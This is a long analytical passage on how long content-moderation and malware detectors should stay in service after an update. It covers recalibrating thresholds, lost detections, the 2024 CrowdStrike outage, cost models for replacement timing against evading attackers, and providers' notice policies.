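The case for long notice periods is strongest for customers whose detectors few people try to evade. A firm that screens its own employees' messages gains little when a release breaks attackers' evasions, but it has to test the new version as thoroughly as anyone else, because an improvement in the provider's tests may not carry over to its messages. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models before they switch. Small customers may have nobody free to do this, and large ones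 may face several changes at once. In November 2026, OpenAI's schedule listed model shutdowns on nine dates between 1 December and 1 April.

### Why an old threshold stops fitting

Consider again the forum that receives 1,000 messages a day, 50 of them threats. Suppose a new version of its detector separates threats from harmless messages better than the old one but gives most messages lower scores. With invented numbers, the results might be:

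| Version and threshold | Threats flagged | Threats that pass | Harmless messages flagged | Share of all messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 38 | 8.3% |
| New, 0.5 | 36 | 14 | 9 | 4.5% |
| New, 0.3 | 47 | 3 | 28 | 7.5% |

If the forum's owner switches versions and leaves the threshold at 0.5, nearly three times as many threats get through, even though the new detector is better. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.3, the new detector makes fewer errors of both kinds than the old one did. Finding that new threshold is called recalibration. OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores "may need recalibration over time".

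To recalibrate, the owner scores the same recent messages with both versions and asks people to label them without seeing the scores. The owner then counts the false positives and false negatives at several thresholds and chooses a threshold. A quicker method, which needs no labels, is to find the threshold at which the new version flags 8.3% of messages, as the old one did. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady but doesn't show whether the new version flags the right messages.

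Labelling takes longer for rare kinds of harm. By the usual formula for sampling error, the forum needs about 140 labelled threats to measure a detection rate of around 90% to within five percentage points. One message in 20 is a threat, so someone has to read about 2,800 messages, which takes roughly eight hours at ten seconds each. For a kind of harm found in one message in 1,000, the same precision would take 140,000 messages and nearly 400 hours. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 categories. Most customers would have to limit their reading to messages that at least one version scored highly, so they would learn little about harm that both versions miss.

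OpenAI has tried to make this easier. When it released its current model in 2024, it said the scores were better calibrated, meaning they more accurately represent the probability that content breaks its policies, and that they would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". Nobody can check the second claim until a successor appears. Even well-calibrated scores would not keep the share of messages flagged the same between versions, because a more accurate model gives fewer middling scores. Calibration also depends on the mix of content. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a collection that was half toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, a comment that scored 0.5 would have about a 5% chance of being toxic, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for that collection.

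Perspective's scores have also shifted. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences originally chosen using Perspective, with 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. By February 2023, only 5,228 sentences still scored 0.75 or more. A site with its threshold at 0.75 would have flagged 79% fewer of the collection's sentences without changing anything itself. An ordinary site probably saw a smaller drop, because the collection was chosen by old scores and so contained unusually many sentences that the old version had overrated.

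Many of the changes were corrections. The 2020 version gave a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, a toxicity score of 0.87, and the later version gave it 0.01. The score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A customer who could have pinned the 2020 version would have avoided recalibrating, but would have kept flagging the sentence about the football club.

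A new version can also change a detector's categories. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* explains that version 7 of the moderation model in Amazon Rekognition, an image and video analysis service, added several categories and modified others. AWS advised customers who used the previous version for video to test the new one and review its labels and confidence scores. If a customer's rule relied on a modified category, it might block the wrong videos, or none, until someone rewrote it.

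### Malware that an update stops catching

An update can improve a detector's average performance and still lose detections that customers relied on. The change in accuracy is the share of files the update newly gets right minus the share it newly gets wrong. If an update catches an extra 5% of malware but misses another 3% that the old version caught, the detection rate rises by two points, but a customer who keeps encountering malware from that 3% is worse off.

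Antivirus products often lost detections in the 2010s. For *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (2014), Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues repeatedly sent 2,185 malware samples to 46 antivirus engines on VirusTotal over 135 days, from November 2012 to March 2013. Forty engines stopped detecting at least one sample they had caught before. Half of the engines lost 15 samples or fewer, under 1% of the collection, but eight lost more than a tenth of it. The worst lost 2,023 samples at some point, and alternated between detecting and missing them an average of more than ten times each.

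Gashi and colleagues could see only the engines' verdicts, so they could only guess why detections were lost. A company may have deleted a signature because it also matched harmless files, or replaced many specific rules with a few general ones. For three engines, lost detections coincided closely with changes in the engine's names for malware, which suggests that rewriting the rules caused the losses. Six engines lost no detections, so frequent updates do not always cause losses.

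In the 2017–18 study comparing products' verdicts over 30 days, Botacin and colleagues found that more than half of the samples lost a detection by at least one product. This is less serious than it sounds, because it can happen even when each product rarely loses a detection. If 60 products scan a sample and each has a 1.2% chance of losing its detection during the month, the chance that at least one does so is above half. More than 90% of the affected samples had also regained their earlier level of detection by the last day. On one day, though, detection of the worldwide samples fell by about 4%.

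Both studies are old, and they tested engines on VirusTotal rather than complete products. More recent evidence comes from research classifiers. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated Android detectors with three months of new apps at a time and counted the malware that the detectors stopped catching after each update. The table gives averages for their main model on two collections of apps.

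| How the detector learned | Newly missed malware per update, 2017–19 apps | Malware detected, 2017–19 apps | Newly missed malware per update, 2014–18 apps | Malware detected, 2014–18 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.2% | 84.0% | 2.9% | 84.9% |
| New apps only, with a penalty for changed outputs | 1.1% | 83.7% | 1.8% | 81.3% |
| All apps so far | 1.2% | 87.1% | 0.5% | 92.3% |

A simpler model stopped detecting up to 6.4% of malware per update. Retraining on all the apps gathered so far worked best in both collections, but Ghiani and colleagues consider it impractical for antivirus companies, which receive hundreds of thousands of new malware samples a day.

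The penalty, adapted from *Positive-Congruent Training*, pushes the new version's outputs towards the old one's. It reduced lost detections, but on the 2014–18 apps it also lowered the share of malware detected from 84.9% to 81.3%. The penalty was two-thirds as strong for files the old version had misclassified as for those it had classified correctly, so it also pulled the new version towards the old one's mistakes. This might help attackers by letting more evasions survive the update, which would raise ρ, although Ghiani and colleagues did not test this. A provider that makes its versions agree to spare customers surprises may therefore lose some of the security benefit of replacing them.

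Updates can cause new false positives as well as missed malware, as CAITLYN's new rules did.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines on 19 July 2024. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported grounded flights, broadcasters off air, and customers without access to healthcare or banking.

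CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, uses a program called a sensor on each customer's machine. The company sends sensors small files of patterns that describe suspicious behaviour, so that it can respond to new attacks without replacing the sensor. The faulty update was one of these files and contained no new model or program code. It was meant to detect misuse of named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data.

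CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch present in the sensor since version 7.11, released in February. Patterns of this type could refer to 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem because their patterns accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never read that position. The first patterns sent to customers also accepted any value there. One of two patterns released on 19 July required a particular value, and the sensor read past the end of the list in memory when it checked for it. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error also crashed Windows. A program that checked pattern files before release had passed this one because it was also built for 21 values.

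CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't restart machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

Customers could already hold their sensors one or two releases behind the latest, but those who thought this pinned the whole detector were mistaken. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the setting did not cover pattern files, which went to every sensor running version 7.11 or later.

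CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also tests every new pattern and releases it to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups if CrowdStrike sees no crashes or sudden rise in false positives. Customers can choose when and where to install these updates.

The failure supports staged releases more than long service lives. If the first group had included 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had waited for the results, the file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A customer who refused all new patterns would have avoided the crash, but would also have gone without protection against new attacks. The age of the sensor's code did not make it safe either, since the mismatch had been there for almost five months. A staged release lasting a few days gives attackers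 little extra time with the old version.

### Published results that moved

Researchers also need a stable detector because they use it to take measurements, and a change in the detector can look like a change in what they are measuring. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

To check how Perspective's unannounced retraining had affected such work, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. HELM had kept each model's score from when the model was added, so its ranking compared scores from different versions of Perspective. After rescoring, 13 models had different toxicity results and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd on the same text.

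The retraining also affected comparisons between methods for making language models less toxic. The paper on one such method, UDDIA, had taken the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. Within months of the UDDIA paper's publication, rescoring reduced UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' scores also fell, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had originally.

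A pinned version would have prevented these errors while it remained in service. Rescoring all the text with any single version would also have prevented them. Pozzobon and colleagues found the errors by rescoring this way, which they could do because other researchers had published the text their models produced. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever a model is added, and rescore every model if the scores for the fixed set have changed.

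Perspective's users will lose that remedy when the service shuts down. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they urge researchers to record the date, threshold and, where possible, the version behind each score. Others can use the archive to check an old result, but not to score the output of a new language model. It leaves out the texts, partly for privacy, so anyone who wants to match scores to texts has to find the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete.

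### Which losses require the old version in service

Depending on the loss, the customer may need the old version to keep making live decisions for a while, or may need only a record of what it did or a copy that researchers can run in tests.

| Loss | What the customer needs | How long the old version must make live decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold no longer fits | Both versions' scores for the same messages | Until the customer has set a new threshold |
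| A formal approval covers only the old version | Time to test the new one | Until the new version is approved |
| The new version crashes or breaks other software | A quick way back | During a trial period after the switch |
| Known malware gets through again | Stored samples and the old verdicts on them | Until the provider has fixed any serious losses |
| Nobody can repeat a published result | Saved texts and scores, or a copy that still runs | Not at all |
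| Someone challenges an old decision | The input, score, threshold and version, and perhaps a copy | Not at all |

Formal approval can take much longer than recalibration. CrowdStrike, for example, puts each Windows sensor release through a Microsoft certification programme, which requires a set of tests. A hospital or bank with its own approval process might have to repeat months of work for each new detector, and it has a good claim to keep the old one until it finishes. But approving a version may provide less assurance than it appears to if other parts of the product keep changing. Microsoft's tests used the pattern files current at the time, so they could not have covered the one that CrowdStrike released on 19 July.

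Lost detections rarely justify keeping an old version for long. Before release, a provider can run stored malware through the new version, compare the verdicts with the old ones and restore the important detections. Signatures can restore detection of exact copies of known files, but not of altered ones. If a serious gap remains, a customer could run both versions for a time and block whatever either one flags, but would then get false positives from both.

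Good records matter most when someone challenges a decision later. Suppose a conference rejects a paper because a detector flagged it as AI-written, and the author appeals six months later. The conference needs the exact text, the score, the threshold and the name of the version. Running the current version on the paper would not show why the conference rejected it. OpenAI suggests storing category scores for audit trails, but customers don't always keep such records. A customer reported on Amazon's support forum, in *Has the model for content moderation in stored video been updated*, that the same video had produced different results in August and October 2022, but the customer had not saved the August labels.

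A saved score cannot settle every dispute. If an author argues that the detector is unfair to people writing in a second language, an investigator would have to run the old version on many other texts, which requires a working copy. This is the best argument for archiving old versions, but an archived version does not have to keep judging new papers. Once it stops, an evasion that works only on that version no longer gets papers accepted.

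## Calculating how long a version should stay in service

A provider that replaces its detector more often pays for more releases but spends less time running versions that attackers have learned to evade. A small cost model can balance these two effects. The one here uses invented dollar figures for illustration, but it shows which facts matter most to a provider choosing a service life.

In this model, each replacement costs C, including the provider's work on the new version and the customers' work in testing it and resetting their thresholds. Once attackers have a reusable evasion, losses are D a day until the version is shut down. The first evasion arrives at the constant rate of λ per day derived earlier from Goodfellow's argument about repeated tries, so the mean time to evasion is 1/λ days. The provider replaces every version after L days, whether or not anyone has evaded it, and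 moves all customers on the same day. The model assumes for now that old evasions never work on the new version.

### The average daily cost

The chance that a version is still unevaded on day t is e^(−λt). Adding this up over a service life of L days gives the expected number of unevaded days:

(1 − e^(−λL))/λ

Each of the remaining days costs D. Adding the cost of one replacement and dividing by L gives the average daily cost:

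[C + D(L − (1 − e^(−λL))/λ)]/L

Keeping a version for one more day costs D multiplied by the chance that attackers have already evaded it, which is D(1 − e^(−λL)). While that is less than the average daily cost, an extra day lowers the average. The best service life is the point where the two are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the optimum condition:

1 − (1 + λL)e^(−λL) = λC/D

A spreadsheet can solve this for L by trial and error. When λL is small, the left side is close to (λL)²/2, which gives a simpler approximation:

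L ≈ √(2C/(λD))

Because of the square root, a replacement that costs four times as much only doubles the best service life.

Reliability engineers have long had the same problem with parts that fail unnoticed. *A summary of block replacement policies* (Nakagawa, 1979) analyses a part that may fail at any time and then costs money until its next scheduled replacement. A single best replacement interval exists if the mean time to failure is longer than C/D. At that interval, the average cost equals D multiplied by the probability that the part fails before it is replaced. This holds for any pattern of failure times, not only for a constant λ.

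### A worked example

If attackers take 100 days on average to evade a version, λ is 0.01 per day. If an evaded version then loses $1,000 a day (D) and a replacement costs $20,000 (C), λC/D is 0.2, and the optimum condition gives a service life of about 82 days.

| Service life | Expected evaded days per version | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | $803 |
| 63 days | 16 | $576 |
| 82 days | 26 | $561 |
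| 180 days | 97 | $647 |
| 365 days | 268 | $788 |
| 641 days | 541 | $875 |
| Never replaced | All days after the first evasion | $1,000 in the long run |

The approximation gives 63 days, which is too short because it overstates the losses from waiting. It assumes that the chance of evasion grows by a full percentage point every day, reaching 82% by day 82. The true chance by then is 56%, because each version can be evaded for the first time only once, and many already have been. The mistake costs only $14 a day, since the average cost changes slowly near its minimum. Any service life from 57 to 125 days comes within 5% of the lowest cost.

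The same calculation can start from a known service life and find the values that would justify it. OpenAI's text-moderation-007 spent 641 days in service, which would be the best choice here if a replacement cost about $99,000 instead of $20,000, or if the cost stayed at $20,000 and attackers took an average of 27 years to find an evasion. Someone defending such a long life on these grounds would have to believe figures like these. The result doesn't show that OpenAI kept the model too long, because it has not published figures for C, D or λ.

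Two detectors with the same mean time to evasion can also have quite different costs. Nakagawa's result makes it possible to compare a constant λ with other patterns, using the same values of C and D:

| How evasions arrive (mean of 100 days in each case) | Best service life | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 82 days | $561 |
| After two stages of search, averaging 50 days each | 77 days | $454 |
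| In 10 days on average for half of versions, 190 for the rest | 134 days | $753 |

The second pattern resembles a guided search, which rarely succeeds at once, so early replacement is more effective against it. In the third pattern, half of the versions have a weakness that attackers find quickly, and the provider can't tell in advance which ones. Frequent scheduled replacement works poorly here because many new versions fail almost immediately. AI-text detectors that fail to flag text from base models are an extreme case.

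### When attackers are too fast for any schedule

Faster attackers call for faster replacement only up to a point. In the table, C stays at $20,000 and D at $1,000 while the mean time to evasion varies.

| Mean time to evasion | λC/D | Best service life | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 0.02 | 215 days | $193 |
| 200 days | 0.1 | 106 days | $412 |
| 100 days | 0.2 | 82 days | $561 |
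| 50 days | 0.4 | 69 days | $748 |
| 25 days | 0.8 | 75 days | $950 |
| 21 days | 0.95 | 101 days | $992 |
| 20 days or less | 1 or more | Never replace | $1,000 |

As attackers get faster, the best service life shrinks to about 67 days, then lengthens again. However long a new version stays in service, it provides at most 1/λ unevaded days on average. Each of those days saves D, so a replacement is worth at most D/λ. If the replacement cost C is at least that much (λC/D ≥ 1), no replacement schedule recovers its cost.

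If attackers need only 10 days on average to evade a new version, each release saves at most $10,000 but costs $20,000. Replacing the detector every month would raise the provider's average cost from $1,000 a day to about $1,350. Query limits that stretched the mean time to evasion from 10 days to 100 would help more. With a new release every 82 days, the average cost would then fall to $561 a day, not counting the burden of the limits themselves. Cheaper releases would also help, as would a second line of defence that reduced the losses from each evasion.

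"Never replace" here means only that scheduled replacement is not worthwhile as a defence against evasion. The provider may still need a new version because of drift or too many false positives. It may also do better by replacing a version when it discovers an evasion than by replacing it on a set date.

### Adding evasions that carry over

So far each new version has started clean. In practice some old evasions still work, and ρ is the share that do. To add this to the model, let q be the chance that attackers find a first evasion during a service life that started clean:

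q = 1 − e^(−λL)

Let p be the chance that a version is already evaded on its first day. It ends its service evaded if it started that way or if attackers evaded it later, which has probability p + (1 − p)q. The evasion then works on the next version with probability ρ. After many releases p settles at a steady value, so p = ρ[p + (1 − p)q]. Solving for p gives

p = ρq/(1 − ρ + ρq)

Only versions that start clean provide any unevaded days, so the average daily cost becomes

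[C + D(L − (1 − p)(1 − e^(−λL))/λ)]/L

With the original figures and a ρ of 0.9, the 82-day schedule gives a q of 0.56 and a p of 0.83, so five versions in six are already evaded on release day. The schedule costs about $1,130 a day, which is more than never replacing the detector would cost.

| ρ | Best service life | Cost at the best life | Cost of the 82-day schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 days | $561 | $561 |
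| 0.2 | 78 days | $645 | $645 |
| 0.4 | 76 days | $746 | $747 |
| 0.6 | 83 days | $873 | $873 |
| 0.7 | 105 days | $944 | $948 |
| 0.8 | Never replace | $1,000 | $1,033 |
| 0.9 | Never replace | $1,000 | $1,131 |

Up to about 0.6, ρ barely changes how often the provider should replace its detector, although it greatly reduces what replacement achieves. Above 0.7, the best life soon becomes infinite. The general condition for some schedule to pay is

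(1 − ρ)D/λ > C

The antivirus results of Yang and colleagues imply that ρ is about 0.9. If ρ is 0.9, each release adds, on average, at most 10 days in which attackers don't evade the detector. Those days are worth at most $10,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of a release.

The model covers a single evasion. If attackers hold several, ρ should be the chance that at least one of them still works after the replacement. With ten independent evasions, each with a 40% chance of surviving, replacement is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $600. That threshold is higher if the evasions exploit the same weakness, but a provider that measures ρ one evasion at a time will still overestimate the value of a new release.

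When releases are cheap, the formula gives a misleading answer if ρ stays fixed. With ρ at 0.9 and C cut to $2,000, it gives a release interval of 8 days, at an average cost of $682 a day. This assumes that each release breaks a tenth of old evasions, however little has changed since the last one. About 26 releases over seven months would then leave only 6% of the original evasions working, but in Yang and colleagues' test about nine-tenths still worked after that time. A frequent release schedule needs a ρ measured between releases that are equally close together, which is probably near 1 for routine updates.

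### FlipIt and attackers who choose when to act

In the replacement model, attackers keep trying at the same rate whatever the provider does. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) drops that assumption. It describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password, a secret key or a computer. Either player can move at any time, taking control of the resource for a fixed cost. Moves are hidden, so players normally learn who was in control only when they move themselves. Each player tries to hold the resource for as long as possible without spending too much on moves.

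For a detector, the provider moves by releasing a new version, and the attacker moves by finding an evasion. The provider's move cost, measured in days of control, is C/D, or 20 days in the worked example. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if one player moves at random at a constant rate, the other does best to move at regular intervals or not at all. Their equation for the best interval is the optimum condition derived above, and their condition for not playing is also the same: λC/D is 1 or more. They state these results for an attacker facing a defender who moves at random, but the results also hold with the roles reversed because the game's rules are the same for both players.

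Once attackers can choose how often to act, the provider can also try to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose finding an evasion costs an attacker $3,000 and then earns $100 a day. An attacker who sees each release and evades it at once profits only if the version lasts more than 30 days. The provider can drive such attackers away by replacing each version slightly sooner than that. In the worked example, this would cost about $667 a day in releases, with no losses from evasion.

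That is more than the $561 of the 82-day schedule, but the two figures are based on different assumptions about the attacker. In FlipIt, attackers take control as soon as they pay, while in the replacement model they must first search for an average of 100 days. FlipIt also assumes that attackers stop when attacking is no longer profitable, but people who evade a detector for fun or for a political cause may continue at a loss. A high ρ also weakens deterrence, because the attacker spends nothing to renew an evasion that survives the next release.

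Van Dijk and colleagues also find that fixed intervals can fail badly against an attacker who learns when the defender moves. The attacker moves right after each defensive move and controls the resource almost all the time, unless the defender moves often enough to make this unprofitable. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, therefore recommends changing passwords at random intervals instead of every 90 days.

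Choosing release dates at random would help a detector's provider much less than changing a password at random times helps its owner. When a password changes without warning, the surprise harms only a thief who has stolen it. A detector's customers need to know when a version will shut down, and attackers can read the same announcement. But knowing the date does not let attackers evade the new version immediately. Unless an old evasion still works, they have to search for a new one after the release.

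The password example also shows that a recommended interval can depend heavily on guesses about attackers. Bowers and colleagues set the cost of a reset at $17, based on a company's help-desk costs, and assume for illustration that control of an account is worth $2 a day. If stealing the password costs an attacker $18, the best average interval between resets is 66 days. If it costs $20, the interval falls to 10 days, because frequent resets make the attacker give up. The defender's net benefit rises only slightly, from about 27 to 30 cents a day. A provider that slightly overestimated its attackers' costs and adopted the 10-day schedule would pay for many more releases without deterring them.

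In FlipIt's simplest form, every defensive move restores control, which corresponds to a ρ of 0. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a variation in which the defender of a computer can patch it cheaply or reinstall its software at greater expense. Patching removes an attacker who used a published flaw but not one who used an unknown flaw. A detector's provider has a similar choice between a routine update and a more expensive release that uses a new kind of signal.

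In *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, Li and Zheng (2019) consider a defender who switches among several system configurations. The attacker learns at once that a switch has happened but has to guess which configuration comes next. If the guess is wrong, the attack fails until the following switch. With four equally strong versions and a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, expected losses from evasion fall by three-quarters. In the worked example, the best interval would grow to 299 days and the average cost would drop to about $237.

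Detectors rarely get this benefit in full. Attackers who can query a hosted detector can probe whichever version is in service, so they don't have to guess. Li and Zheng also assume that the time needed for each attack is independent of earlier attacks, but an attacker who has saved evasions of an old version can reuse them as soon as the provider returns to it.

### When a customer should install a new version

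The replacement model treats C as fixed, but a customer's cost of switching may fall if they wait. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, study this for software patches, which close security holes but sometimes break the software. As a patch ages, other users discover its faults, so a customer who waits is less likely to install a bad patch unknowingly. But the longer they wait, the more likely it is that someone has exploited the unpatched hole.

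Beattie and colleagues recommend patching as soon as

(chance of a bad patch × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from it

Researchers examined 136 entries from a public list of security flaws, dating from 1999 to 2001. Of these, 24 had no patch, 92 had a patch that was never revised, and 20 had one that the maker later revised or withdrew. About 18% of the patches were therefore faulty. Notice of a fault came after a median of 17.5 days, but in one case it took 500. The researchers suggest installing patches after 10 or 30 days, since few faults came to light just after those points. With only 20 faulty patches, neither of these waiting times is precise, and the data are too old to guide anyone patching today.

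Each site must estimate its own chance of a break-in, because a private server behind a firewall and a controversial public website face very different risks. The rule is also flawed because it finds the day on which the expected costs of bad patches and break-ins are equal, which is not generally the day on which their sum is lowest. To minimise the total, a customer should wait as long as each extra day reduces the expected loss from bad patches by more than it increases the expected loss from break-ins.

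For detectors, this supports letting the old and new versions overlap for a while. A hospital can stay on the old version for a few weeks while less cautious customers find the new one's faults. This depends on some customers switching early, and Beattie and colleagues joke that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A staged release avoids the problem because the provider chooses who switches first.

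### What a provider can measure

The model needs four inputs, and a provider can measure some of them much better than others.

| Input | What the provider can measure | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost of a replacement | Its own staff time, computing and testing | Customers' work, and harm from faults in the new version |
| λ, rate of first evasions | Results of its own attack tests, number of queries, dates of known evasions | Evasions nobody reported, and searches on private copies |
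| D, daily loss after evasion | Fraud or clean-up costs that customers report | Harm to people, and how widely attackers share the evasion |
| ρ, transfer to the next version | Share of collected evasions that pass the new version | Whether evasions it never collected behave the same way |

Halving or doubling one input at a time, with ρ at 0, changes the best service life from 82 days as follows:

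| Input changed | If half as large | If twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| C, originally $20,000 | 53 days | 138 days |
| D, originally $1,000 | 138 days | 53 days |
| Mean time to evasion, originally 100 days | 69 days | 106 days |

Misestimating λ by a factor of two adds little to the daily cost. A provider that expected a mean time to evasion of 100 days would replace each version after 82 days. If the true mean were 50 days, it would pay $752 a day, compared with $748 on the best schedule. If the true mean were 200 days, it would pay $424 instead of $412. A tenfold error would add more. The provider would pay $284 a day instead of $193 if the true mean were 1,000 days, and $1,122 if it were 10 days, compared with $1,000 for never replacing the version.

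Data from past versions can narrow the range. Suppose attackers took an average of 100 days to first evade each of five earlier versions. If evasions arrive at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for the true mean runs from 49 to 308 days. The corresponding best service lives span a much narrower range, from 69 to 127 days. The dates of first evasions are hard to obtain, because a provider usually learns of an evasion some time after attackers began using it, and may never learn of some. Late discovery makes versions seem to have lasted longer than they did.

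Transfer is the input most worth testing before release, because a schedule that looks useful can be wasteful if the assumed value is wrong. The test also takes fairly little work. A provider can keep some of the evasions it has collected out of the new training data, run them against the candidate version and count how many pass.

Drift usually degrades a detector gradually, so it requires a different kind of estimate. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast the accuracy of the current model and possible future models, then weigh the expected errors against the cost of retraining. They express that cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong.

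On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future retrained 5.6 times on average when the cost ratio was 0.1, and never when it was 0.9. A common method that retrains whenever it detects a shift in the data ignores the cost of retraining, and it retrained about once at both ratios. At 0.9, its total cost was 3.27, compared with 2.68 for the perfect schedule and 2.69 for Regol and colleagues' own method. They acknowledge that the cost ratio is hard to estimate, but report that giving their method a wrong ratio did not significantly harm its performance. None of their tests involved an attacker who responded to the retraining.

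A large service should replace its detector more often than a small one with similar customers. Part of C, such as the cost of training the new version, is the same however many customers there are, while each customer adds to both the cost of switching and the losses from evasion. The fixed part is therefore smaller per customer for a large service. A large service also tends to attract more attackers, which raises λ.

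Adding everyone's costs together can hide who pays them. With the same $20,000 replacement and 100-day mean time to evasion, the best service life is 299 days for a group of customers that loses $250 a day, such as firms that screen their own employees' messages. For a group that loses $4,000 a day, such as public forums, it is about 36 days. Any shutdown date between the two would be too early for the first group and too late for the second.

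## Notice periods, emergency retirement and archived versions

Most providers set notice periods for all their models at once, so a detector usually gets the same notice as a chatbot model.

### What providers promise now

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. For image generators and specialised variants, such as models tuned for programming, the minimum is three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In August 2026 OpenAI also promised customers "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but by November it had removed that sentence from its policy.

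The policy has no separate category for detectors. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down its text-moderation models on 27 October 2025. Both dates were the same for o1-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model. The company has sometimes given much less notice. In March 2023, it set a shutdown date for four Codex models, which wrote program code, three days after the notice.

Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from many companies, also applies general rules. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched since 7 September 2026 get six months' notice and the rest get 45 days. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees older models at least 12 months on the service. AWS's *OpenAI*, Bedrock's catalogue of OpenAI models, lists the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers alongside general-purpose models.

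During the notice period for a newer Bedrock model, new customers cannot start using it, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. These limits reduce the number of people who can probe a version before it is retired, although attackers with active accounts can continue.

Bedrock's filters, called Guardrails, come in two tiers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced the Standard tier and describes it as stronger against prompt attacks than the older Classic tier. Customers choose when to switch. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives no retirement date for Classic and suggests that customers might stay on it if they have tuned certain thresholds for it and not yet retested them.

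Amazon Rekognition, the image and video service, gave customers less choice. AWS planned to start moving accounts automatically from version 6.1 of its moderation model to version 7 on 13 May 2024. Customers who asked by 30 April could stay on version 6.1 until 10 June, four weeks longer.

Google's text moderation service offers two model versions. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API*, customers who don't specify a version get the older one, whereas a rolling alias would move them to the newer one automatically. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access to Perspective or for higher limits in February 2026, ten months before the service's shutdown.

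Microsoft deprecated its detector Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027, which gives customers more than three years' notice. In July 2025, it promised at least 60 days' notice for the generally available OpenAI models it hosts. The comparison is uneven because Content Moderator is a whole product and its customers have to move to a different one, Azure AI Content Safety.

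ClamAV's policy is the only one of these written specifically for a detector. It sets fixed support periods but allows early retirement on four months' notice if an old version prevents the use of new detection technology. The team also extends deadlines when upgrading is hard. *End of life (EOL) policy change, 0.103 one year extension* (2023) gave users of version 0.103 another year because later releases changed the build system and required tools for the programming language Rust.

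None of these policies lists a known evasion as a reason for shorter notice. OpenAI's safety exception might cover one, but the company doesn't define which concerns qualify.

### What notice costs after an evasion

The scheduled-replacement model changed versions on fixed dates. A provider can instead replace a version after learning that attackers have evaded it. On average a version lasts 1/λ days before its first evasion. Suppose it then stays exposed for δ days, which includes the time to discover the evasion, prepare a successor and move the customer. Each cycle costs C for the replacement and D for each exposed day, so the average daily cost is

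(C + Dδ)/(1/λ + δ)

A 14-day response costs about $298 a day when the mean time to evasion is 100 days, D is $1,000 and C is $20,000. The table adds notice periods to those 14 days, assuming the customer moves on the last day allowed.

| Notice after the 14-day response | Exposed days | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | $298 |
| 45 days, Bedrock's shorter period | 59 | $497 |
| 60 days, Microsoft's minimum for hosted OpenAI models | 74 | $540 |
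| 183 days, about OpenAI's usual minimum | 197 | $731 |

The best fixed schedule in the same example, a new version every 82 days, cost $561 a day. Replacing a version after an evasion is cheaper only if the exposure lasts less than 82 days. The break-even exposure, found by setting the formula equal to the lowest scheduled cost and solving for δ, always equals the best scheduled service life, provided that a best schedule exists and old evasions never carry over.

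A fixed schedule also lets the provider announce the shutdown date on the day of release, so customers get 82 days' notice without any extra exposure. The formula does not account for this advantage. If notice starts only after an evasion, each day of notice adds a day of exposure.

The table assumes that the successor stops the old evasion. A provider that has a copy of the evasion can test this before release, but attackers may have others. If attackers could already evade 40% of successors at release, and the provider took another 14 days to respond each time, the average cost of the 14-day response would rise from $298 to $459.

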